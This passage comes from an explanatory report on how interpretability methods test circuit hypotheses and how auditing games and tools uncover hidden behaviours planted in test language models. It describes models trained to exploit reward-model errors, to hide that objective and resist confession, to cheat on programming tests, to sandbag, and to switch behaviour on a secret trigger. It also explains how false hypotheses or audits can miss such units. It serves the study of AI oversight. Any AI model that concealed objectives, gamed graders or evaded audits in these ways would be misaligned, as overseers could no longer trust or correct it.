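2. Choose a random input for which D should have the same value. D should be 0 for three of the four kinds of request, so this might be a harmless factual question.
3. Choose a random input that agrees with the harmless factual question on "harmful", such as a harmless story, and take A from it. Choose another that agrees on "fictional", such as a harmful factual question, and take B from that.
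4. Compute D from these activations. Both are 0, so the model complies, which is the right answer for the reference input.

None of the activations in this run came from the reference input, yet the answer is still right. In a deeper network, the algorithm repeats the third step at each node until it reaches the inputs. If one activation feeds two later nodes, the algorithm can draw a different input for each route. Unimportant nodes get their activations from a random input, and all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share the same random input.

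Suppose a researcher thinks that the model refuses every harmful request and that fiction plays no part. A and D would then both stand for "harmful", and B would not matter. The algorithm keeps A's value but draws B at random. Harmless requests still get the right answer, but the model now refuses half of the harmful requests, whether or not they are fictional. Half of those answers are wrong, and the overall error rate rises from 0 to 25%.

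### The score

Researchers usually measure the result by the loss, a number that is higher when the model's predictions are worse. They compare the scrubbed model with the original and with a random baseline, usually the original model with its outputs shuffled among the inputs:

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − model loss) / (random-baseline loss − model loss)

With a scrubbed loss of 0.4, a model loss of 0.2 and a baseline of 1.0, the score is 1 − (0.4 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2) = 75%. In the refusal example, the loss is the error rate. Shuffling makes the model refuse a random quarter of requests, regardless of which quarter it should refuse, so it is wrong 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5% of the time. The hypothesis that ignores fiction therefore scores 1 − 0.25/0.375 = 33%, and the correct one scores 100%.

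The score can be negative, and it can exceed 100% if the swaps happen to improve the model's predictions, so it is not the share of the mechanism that the researcher has understood.

### A model that checks brackets

Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The model judged whether strings of up to 40 brackets were balanced, meaning that every opening bracket had a matching closing bracket. It was right on 99.99% of the random test strings. The researchers had already analyzed the model by hand, and they used causal scrubbing to test how good their explanation was.

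A balanced string has to pass two checks. It must have as many opening as closing brackets, and, reading from right to left, the opening brackets must never outnumber the closing ones. For example, "())(" passes the count check but fails the nesting check at once, because it ends with an opening bracket.

The researchers proposed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carried the result of the count check to the output, while head 2.1 carried the result of the nesting check. (The number before the point is the layer, counted from zero.) This hypothesis scored 88%. But head 2.0 also responded to strings that begin with a closing bracket, which can never be balanced. When the researchers added this check to the hypothesis for heads 1.0 and 2.0, the score rose to 93%.

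They then tried to explain where the heads' information came from. For the count check, they pointed to head 0.0, which attends to all the brackets from a given position onwards and computes the proportion that are opening brackets. They predicted the direction in which it writes this proportion, and let the algorithm swap any part of the output that their prediction didn't capture. For the nesting check, they proposed that earlier parts of the model tested each position separately and head 2.1 combined the results. This explanation scored only 77% until they accounted for head 0.0 also attending slightly to earlier brackets.

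| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads carry the two checks | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with the first bracket included | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also explains the inputs to the count check | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead explains the inputs to the nesting check | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Explains the inputs to both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
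| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The scores fell as the explanation became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. The nesting check is especially sensitive to mistakes because head 2.1 treats a string as unbalanced if any position looks wrong. The algorithm could fill up to 40 positions from different strings, and one bad swap was enough to make the scrubbed model reject a balanced string.

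The researchers concluded that their explanation was wrong in several small ways. It may have left out some of the routes that information takes, or described some features slightly incorrectly. For example, they had some evidence that head 1.1 detected certain nesting failures and passed that information to head 2.0 along a route that they had treated as unimportant.

It is hard to say whether 72% is a good score. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance, whatever the input, would give a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, more than twice as high. It still scores 72% because the shuffled baseline's loss is so high. The original model is extremely confident, and confident mistakes add heavily to this kind of loss. The researchers acknowledged the problem after publication but argued that the explanation still captured something, since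 the scrubbed model would probably beat the constant guess if its probabilities were made less extreme. The accuracy figures support this argument, since the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

In another control, the researchers treated head 0.0 as irrelevant and replaced its output with its output on a random string. The score for the count check was still 84%, so specifying what the head computes raised it by only four percentage points, to 88%.

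### Induction in a small language model

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested a better-known explanation on a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no feed-forward networks. Suppose a text mentions Mr. Dursley, whose surname the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the earlier "urs" and promotes it as the next token.

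An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, and the match between them determines how much attention each earlier position gets. The head copies information, called the value, from the positions it attends to. On the standard account, the query depends only on the current token, "urs". The key at "ley" depends only on the token before it, which another head has copied there, and the value is just "ley".

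The researchers tested this on web text that ended in tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss on these examples was 0.160. When they replaced the output of its two induction heads with their output on unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. They used this loss as the zero point, instead of the loss with shuffled outputs, so each score measures how much of the 0.053 difference a hypothesis recovers. The table shows the scores when they scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys or values separately, and all together.

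| What the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tokens in the standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of first-layer heads attending to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full output of four first-layer heads for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
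| A simplified version of three of those heads, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account left out how the first layer changes a token's representation before the induction heads read it. It also left out longer matches. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" occur earlier in the text, and the heads seem to respond more strongly when two tokens match than when only one does.

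The researchers got the 91% score while leaving four heads unexplained and letting them run as normal. Three of these heads mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, attending to another copy of "Democratic" gives the same result as attending to "Democratic" itself. The researchers therefore treated the three heads as if they attended only to the current token, and let the algorithm swap out any other effect. This lowered the score to 86%, but they preferred the new hypothesis because it was more specific.

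A person could not fully understand even the final hypothesis. It narrowed down which routes through the model mattered but did not state what every component on those routes computed. The standard account's score of 35% did not surprise the researchers, and some of the people who had originally described induction heads guessed it roughly right when asked. Experts evidently knew that the account was a simplification, but someone who had read only the short version would not have known how much it left out.

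The scores for the two models are not comparable because 0% corresponds to a different loss for each. The standard account's 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Against a baseline with a loss of 2.16, the same result would have scored 98%. Anyone who reads "98% of the loss recovered" in an audit therefore needs to know which loss counted as 0%.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

Redwood Research warned that causal scrubbing does not always reject a hypothesis that is false or incomplete in an important way. A hypothesis passes most easily when it makes almost no specific claims. If every node of the interpretation stands for "everything about the input", no two different inputs are equivalent, so the algorithm has nothing to swap and the hypothesis scores 100% without explaining anything. If one node stands for "sorts the list", the test can't show which sorting method the model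 uses. To find out, the researcher would have to break that node into steps and test those.

A hypothesis can also pass because of which inputs the test uses. The first explanation of the bracket model scored 88% even though it overlooked that two of the heads check the first bracket, and the score gave no sign of the omission. In random strings, the properties that reveal an unbalanced string tend to occur together, so a hypothesis that names the wrong one can still score well. The researchers also left out strings designed to fool such models, on which the bracket model did worse.

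For an auditor, the worst case is a component that does nothing on any test input. Suppose a unit outputs 0 unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, and the phrase makes the model abandon its usual rules. If the test data doesn't contain the phrase, every swap replaces 0 with 0. A hypothesis that leaves out the unit would then score no worse, even though the unit is the part of the model that the auditor most needs to find.

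Errors can also cancel. Suppose a model should add up a list of numbers, and the last number is always 1 or −1, equally often. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2 by mistake, so its average error is 2. A researcher proposes that the model ignores the last number, so causal scrubbing replaces it with the last number from a random list. Half the time the number stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes a −1, which offsets the mistake and leaves no error. In the remaining quarter, a −1 becomes a 1 and the error is 4. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

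Comparing the answers one input at a time would expose this. The Redwood researchers chose to compare averages because they often wanted to explain an average, such as how well a model does on a test set. They also didn't want to reject an explanation for failing to reproduce the noise that interference between overlapping features adds to the outputs. Comparing averages is reasonable when the question is about average performance, but an auditor asking why a model complied with one particular request needs the comparison for that request.

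In one of the researchers' own examples, a false hypothesis makes the model look better than it is. The model is asked about a yes-or-no fact that it can't work out. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model sensibly guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points.

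Under the false hypothesis that the model knows the right answer in hard rounds, the algorithm may replace a hard round whose answer is "yes" with an easy round in which the model guessed "yes". This happens half the time, and the scrubbed model then earns 10 points for an answer it never knew. Easy rounds get slightly worse, but the average score rises to about 2.6 because the hypothesis lets the algorithm use the right answers to choose the swaps.

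Something similar happened with the bracket model when the researchers split the inputs to head 2.1 into several terms and took each term from a different string. This should have made the test harder, yet the score rose from 77% to 84%. Mixing the strings had diluted signals that would have made head 2.1 reject a balanced string, so the researchers decided the improvement was not legitimate.

The researchers suggested adding an opponent who looks for swaps, among those the hypothesis allows, that change the result the most. In the bracket experiment, the opponent could insist on taking all the terms from the same string, which would bring the score back to 77%. But the opponent may want to divide the model into parts that don't fit the original graph, and the researchers had no way to combine the two descriptions. They also suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.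 One of the method's developers later regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses, and thought it would have been better to describe it as a way of deriving a strong prediction from a hypothesis, since a false hypothesis can lead to true predictions.

A low causal scrubbing score is more informative than a high one. If the hypothesis correctly describes the mechanism on the tested inputs, the swaps it permits should not affect performance, so a large drop shows that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

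Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, two of the method's developers, discussed the state of the field in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue that also included Neel Nanda. One participant opened by arguing that existing work did not explain much of models' performance and was still far from useful. Recent results with learned dictionaries had made this participant somewhat more optimistic, but had not changed the conclusion. Anthropic's later attribution graphs also captured only a small part of what a model was doing.

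### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing changes activations in ways that should not change the output if the hypothesis is right. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford had been developing a related approach since 2020, in which researchers make changes that should alter the output and check whether the new output matches the hypothesis's prediction. They treat the network and the proposed algorithm as two causal models, one detailed and one simple. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

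The practical test is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces an activation with its value from a source input, then does the same to the matching variable in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then y = S + c. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 9). S is 9 for the source, so putting it into the base run of the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the activation that supposedly holds S from the network's source run into its base run. If the network also returns 12, the network and the algorithm agree on this test. If the activation instead holds b + c, it is 14 for the source, and the network returns 1 + 14 = 15. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the outputs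 agree.

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some explanations that the other rejects. Interchange interventions require a hypothesis to correctly predict the output after a swap, so a vague hypothesis can't pass by forbidding every swap, as it can under causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing separates the routes through a network, which lets it mix activations from more inputs and sometimes expose mistakes that interchange interventions miss. However, this can take exponentially longer as the hypothesis grows.

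Both methods normally check only the final output, although the full definition of causal abstraction also covers the steps in between. An algorithm with an invented step that never affects the output could therefore pass. A nearly correct explanation can also fail. For example, a network might simulate a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the explanation might be identical except for rounding each number slightly more. Every step would be almost exactly right, but the rounding differences would grow until the two simulations gave completely different answers. A test of the final output would reject this explanation, even though a test of the individual steps would score it highly.

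### One network, several algorithms

More than one algorithm may pass every interchange test. For example, suppose a network stores three numbers in a layer, h = (a, b, c), and adds them in a single step to get y = a + b + c. One researcher proposes that it first adds a and b. To test this, they patch the direction in which a and b increase equally. With the same inputs as before, a + b is 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run, so the patch adds 3 to each of the two numbers. The layer becomes (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as predicted.

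A second researcher proposes that the network first adds b and c. Their sum is 5 in the base run and 14 in the source run, so the patch adds 4.5 to each. The layer becomes (1, 6.5, 7.5), and the output is 15, again as predicted. Both proposals would pass the test for any choice of numbers, but they describe different steps, and the network performs neither because it adds all three numbers at once.

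In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happens. According to *ScrubID*, they enumerated the possible explanations of Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false inputs, and of small networks. They tried both finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither method led to a unique answer. With the first, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

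Such small networks may exaggerate the problem. A function of two true-or-false inputs has only four cases, so it rules out few explanations, and a richer behaviour would rule out more. But a large language model also contains far more candidate circuits, and nobody can enumerate them to see how many would pass.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. This seems right in the addition example. Either researcher could predict the output for any three numbers and change it at will by patching. They would be wrong only if they claimed to know the order in which the network adds the numbers. Having more than one explanation is a more serious problem when the explanations agree on the tests but disagree elsewhere, as "refuses harmful requests" and "refuses requests about weapons" would if every harmful request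 in an audit mentioned a weapon.

*ScrubID* proposes reporting this ambiguity as part of the result. It runs several diagnostic checks on the candidate circuits in a transformer, issues a certificate if any check fails, and records which check failed. It also highlights the circuit with the shortest description among those that reproduce the behaviour. This gives researchers a consistent way to choose, but training doesn't guarantee that a model uses the mechanism that is easiest to describe. The software supports activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing, but its reported results use only activation patching.

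### When the mapping does the work

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. In the addition example, the mapping was a direction in one layer. Distributed alignment search, which did well in the benchmark described earlier, learns such directions from data. But the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex mappings.

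Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly general assumptions, some mapping can match any network to any algorithm. The rough reason is that if a layer has a different activation for every input, a sufficiently complex mapping can recover the input from the activation and calculate the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required output. The mapping can therefore make the test succeed even if the network computed none of the variables.

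They also showed in experiments that, with flexible mappings, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task from Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 study, even though these models could not do the task.

Researchers could respond by allowing only linear mappings, which can do less of the computation themselves. There is a good deal of evidence that language models represent many concepts as directions. But this restriction assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, which the test can't confirm, and the test will miss anything important that the model represents non-linearly. If researchers allow more complex mappings, they need a principled way to decide when a mapping is too powerful, and Sutter and colleagues did not find one. Trying the same class of mapping on a randomised network is at least a useful control.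 If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Choosing a circuit also raises a statistical problem. Even if a circuit keeps 87% of a model's performance, other circuits of the same size might do as well, and some of its parts might be unnecessary. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts.

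One of the easier tests to pass compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size. A randomly chosen circuit would have only a 1% chance of beating 99 others chosen the same way. But most random selections of components break a model, so a circuit can pass this test and still be far from a full explanation. A stricter test compares the circuit with the whole model on each input. If they are equivalent, each should do better than the other about half the time. If the model did better on 700 of 1,000 inputs, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance.

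Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits deliberately built into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The tests therefore seem able to identify a real circuit, and they show that published circuits differ in quality.

Testing for statistical significance does not solve the problem of cancelling errors, though. In the example of the model that adds 2 by mistake, the scrubbed version does better than the original on a quarter of the inputs, worse on another quarter and equally well on the rest. A test that only counts how often each version does better would therefore show no difference. To detect the false hypothesis, a researcher would have to compare the two versions' answers directly and notice that half of them had changed.

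## Which tools found the hidden behaviours planted in test models?

Researchers can check a test for circuits by building a known circuit into a model and seeing whether the test finds it. Auditing games apply the same idea to whole investigations. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group, or an AI agent, tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers can measure how much each tool helps by varying which ones the auditors may use.

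### A model that exploited errors in its own grading

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a specially trained version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's hidden objective concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. A second model, called the reward model, learns to imitate human judgements and scores the chatbot's responses. These scores contain errors, and a chatbot with information about the errors could exploit them even when doing so made its answers worse for the user.

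The researchers first taught Haiku that reward models make 52 such errors, all fictional. They had a language model write paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents about a supposed University of Oxford study of biases in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and give lower scores to responses that recommend seeing a doctor. After training Haiku on the documents, the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of the errors but not the other five.

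A model could learn 47 odd habits without having any general objective, so the researchers tested it on biases it had never practised. It exploited the five it had only read about much more often than before. They also gave it several news articles and asked about one of them. A different article announced a new bias, such as a preference for code blocks. The model was more likely to adopt the new habit if that article attributed the preference to reward models rather than to, for example, mathematicians. When the researchers repeated the training without the fictional documents, these effects were much weaker. They thus obtained a causal account of the behaviour without reading the model's activations.

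The model still sometimes admitted its objective when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The researchers therefore included among the 52 biases a strong one against responses that mention reward-model errors, and they trained the model on prompts designed to extract a confession.

### How three of the four teams succeeded

The teams had up to about three days. They first searched for anything concerning, and the organisers then asked them to explain why the model tended to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the five biases it had not been trained to show. To win, a team had to attribute this tendency to what the model had learned about reward models and name more than 90% of the biases.

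Three teams received the model's weights and a large sample of its training data. The sample included 4.5 million sequences of general text, of which only about 450 came from the fictional documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its responses. The times in the table show how long a team took to discover that the model had information about reward-model biases, after which the full list was easy to find.

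| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | One autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Autoencoder features and prefilled responses | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no autoencoders | Prefilled responses and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and responses only | Did not find the objective | 14+ | 70+ |

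Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team. One member, in New York, solved the game before most of the others, in California, had woken up, so the organisers let the rest continue separately. This researcher ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features active at the full stop. After checking almost 200, the researcher found one whose strongest examples in the training data were the fictional documents.

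Team 2 took a longer route. They chatted with the model, listed its odd habits, and found a feature that became active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. Similar features led them to training examples in which the organisers had accidentally left the tags of a hidden scratchpad. The team used these tags in prefills, which are response openings that an auditor writes and the model continues. Finally, they put the habits they had found into one prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was about reward-model biases.

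Team 3 also used prefills, starting the response with a made-up scratchpad in which the model was reminding itself what not to mention, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, so the team planned to search the training data for those terms. But they first searched for Carlos Mendoza, an invented person whose name they had seen in another part of the data, and the name happened to appear in one of the fictional documents. Marks and colleagues doubt that this accident changed the outcome, since the planned search would have succeeded immediately.

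Team 4 came close but never found the cause of the model's odd behaviours. When they asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, its average answer was 8.5. But they identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, and without the training data they couldn't rule out that someone had trained each behaviour into the model directly.

### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

Team 1's speed may not have been a success for interpretability, though the researchers at first took it as one. They then tried a semantic search, which uses a small language model to find documents similar in meaning to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the fictional documents ranked 20th. This search didn't use the model under audit, so it couldn't have uncovered anything hidden inside it. The autoencoder feature might likewise have responded only to a resemblance between the sentence and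 the documents, both of which were about AI systems behaving badly.

The autoencoder did better in later comparisons. Semantic search usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation with a chocolate-filled recipe, while the autoencoder could still lead to the right feature. In the clearest case, the researchers looked only at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations. Of the autoencoder's million features, 83 were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of those were about reward-model biases. Semantic search could not have found them from this marker because it appears in every chat.

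None of the winning teams found the biases by tracing a mechanism. Teams 1 and 2 used the autoencoder to find documents, then identified the biases from those documents and the model's answers to direct questions. Team 3 had access to the model's weights but never used them.

In a follow-up study, Marks and colleagues, who already knew the hidden behaviour, strengthened or weakened one feature at a time and measured how this affected the probability of a surprising output, such as chocolate in a lasagne recipe. Features about reward-model biases ranked high, but only when the researchers made large changes and ignored whether the probability rose or fell. For some biases, strengthening the relevant feature made the behaviour less likely, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiment connected the features to the behaviour but did not show the steps between them.

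The game didn't require those steps. Marks and colleagues define an objective by behaviour, so a model has one if it acts consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including new ones. The teams still had to give a cause, and the organisers' earlier experiments confirmed their answer. In a real audit, nobody has run those experiments. Finding a feature for flaws in reward models, and documents about such flaws, would show only that the model has the information, so the auditor would still need a test like the one with the news articles.

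The follow-up study also measured how well behavioural methods got the model to reveal its secret. With one of Team 3's prefills, 11% of responses mentioned reward models or the training method, although the model had been trained to resist such attacks. When the researchers had the model continue ordinary text about an AI assistant instead of a chat, 11.4% of the continuations revealed important information about the biases. Having it write the user's side of the conversation worked 1.2% of the time, and adding random noise to its activations worked less than 1% of the time. Low rates can be enough if an auditor can draw thousands of samples and somebody notices the revealing ones. Team 3 had also tried sampling from an empty prompt, but missed brief mentions of the biases in the results.

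### Auditing without the training data

All three successful teams ended up searching the training data, which outside auditors usually can't see. In a 2025 study, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The agent could succeed with an autoencoder trained on text that included the fictional documents, but it failed with one trained on text without them. This suggests that the autoencoder had worked largely as a complicated way to search those documents.

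Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 with NLAs, which describe activations in words. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the documents, and gave each to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. Agents with the sparse autoencoder found features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias, and they did no better than agents without the autoencoder.

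In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read the NLA's descriptions of the response. Some of these described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. Such descriptions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the earlier study had found its two features. But the NLA was a modified copy of the model under audit, so it began with whatever that model had learned from the documents. Making such a copy requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an auditor may not.

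The result has other limits. The NLA had to read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had already located a relevant feature. At a layer two thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect habits they had already seen to a common cause. A report could also win by showing that the model had information about its biases as a documented phenomenon, and the researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence of this from the model's internals. That scoring is reasonable for this game because the organisers had established the cause separately, but it rewards identifying what information the model has more than testing whether that information causes the behaviour.

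Agents that could search only the general text, which contained the fictional documents, did better than agents that could also search the examples from later training. The agents tended to assume that misbehaviour came from later training, so those with access to these examples spent their time searching them. Agents with only the general text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no further advantage.

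### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single model with one hidden behaviour is a narrow basis for comparing tools. In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 test models that cover 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback when the user works at Anthropic.

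The researchers created two versions of each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They trained one version on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the behaviour had occurred. They then trained each version not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). Supervised fine-tuning gave the model rewritten, unrevealing answers to imitate. KTO also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and led to fewer confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training produced 56 models.

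The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the test model and write the test model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers compared this basic setup with 12 others that each added one tool, and ran each of the 13 setups 16 times per model. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run was a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

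Chat alone found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool reached 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many different plain-text openings for the test model to continue. Similar tools that generated the user's messages or prefilled the model's responses reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, the same three techniques were no better than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little on any type of model.

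These averages combine very different results for models trained on documents and models trained on conversations. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% after KTO. Since each of the four groups contains 14 models, its overall rate of 58.0% implies about 31% on the models trained on conversations. One likely reason is that continuing plain text resembles how the document models were trained. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

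The tools that used the model's internals showed the same pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. After KTO, they lowered the rate by more than three percentage points on both kinds of model. An auditor who tested these tools on only one group could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

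All of these rates are somewhat generous because the agent gets ten guesses. If only one is correct, somebody in a real audit would still have to rule out the other nine.

### Tools that read and tools that intervene

Sheshadri and colleagues group their tools by access. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also use its internals. This differs from the distinction between reading a model and intervening on it, because writing a new prompt is an intervention, and an auditor with full access to a model's internals may only read them.

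| Tool | Access to internals | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | No | Changes the input | 35.5% |
| Prefills, generated user messages, plain text | No | Changes the input | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model | No | Changes the input in many ways | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | Reads the results of Petri's changes to the input | 30.9% |
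| Sparse autoencoders, logit lens | Yes | Reads activations | Little benefit |
| Activation oracles | Yes | Reads activations | Beat chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering towards confession | Yes | Changes activations | Beat chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | Changes activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools all intervene on the input. Intervening doesn't always help, though, since steering towards honesty cut the success rate by 13 points. Most of these interventions were also used to collect clues rather than to test an explanation. If an auditor prefills a response and the model mentions a secret, the auditor has a hypothesis about the model's behaviour that still needs checking.

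The audit of the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers involved both stages. Chatting rarely exposed the behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, many of the imagined users worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as an employee of different AI companies and compared the feedback. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, both after supervised fine-tuning. Varying the user's employer was a proper causal test of what changes the output, but it did not show how the model produces the flattery.

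Sparse autoencoder features sometimes helped the agent find a hidden behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using a sparse autoencoder, 14 using an activation oracle, and 15 using prefills with a helper model. The autoencoder helped because features about government and the regulation of AI prompted the agent to ask about particular policies. This is the study's strongest evidence for autoencoders, but the model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop and tune their tools.

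### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues often found that a tool produced informative output when they tested it separately but didn't help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues compared black-box and white-box ways of getting models to reveal secrets, using fixed tests instead of an agent conducting an investigation. Because of this gap, such tests can show that a tool exposes useful evidence, but not that an auditor would recognise it.

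The agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it had prefills, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of a prefill. The helper model was so valuable partly because it used such tools for the agent.

Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct that wasn't real, and the agent followed up these false confessions. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified the hidden behaviour more often in a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often in a model that cared strongly about animal welfare (37 runs, down from 60). Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that hadn't, and many of their questions were about possible problems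 Petri had flagged.

Agents sometimes saw relevant evidence and still didn't identify the hidden behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. This also happened with black-box tools. Petri's summaries plainly described another model's growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

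Part of the gap is due to the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. In October 2026, Rosu and Wang showed in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that the same model could learn to audit much better. They trained it by having it investigate models whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour and rewarding its investigations.

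The researchers' first attempts to train an auditing agent produced bad auditors. Rewarding the agent for transcripts that looked concerning taught it to manufacture alarming findings, and rewarding it for naming the planted behaviour taught it to assert conclusions it hadn't established. The researchers got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when half of the training cases had no planted behaviour. These harmless cases were needed to keep false alarms rare. The resulting agent scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its skills carried over to AuditBench models.

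The best agent had also changed its method. It varied one scenario after another and treated the responses as data, whereas the badly rewarded agents had pressed for confessions. It had no access to activations and improved by running better-controlled experiments on the input, which is the part of the causal approach that any auditor can use.

### Hidden abilities and hidden triggers

Black-box tools did best on AuditBench, where models would show their hidden behaviours to an auditor who found the right situation. In a 2025 auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors instead had to identify sandbagging models, which perform worse than they can on capability tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough for this. A sandbagging model's weak answer can look just like one from a model that lacks the ability, so there may be nothing odd in the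 output to investigate.

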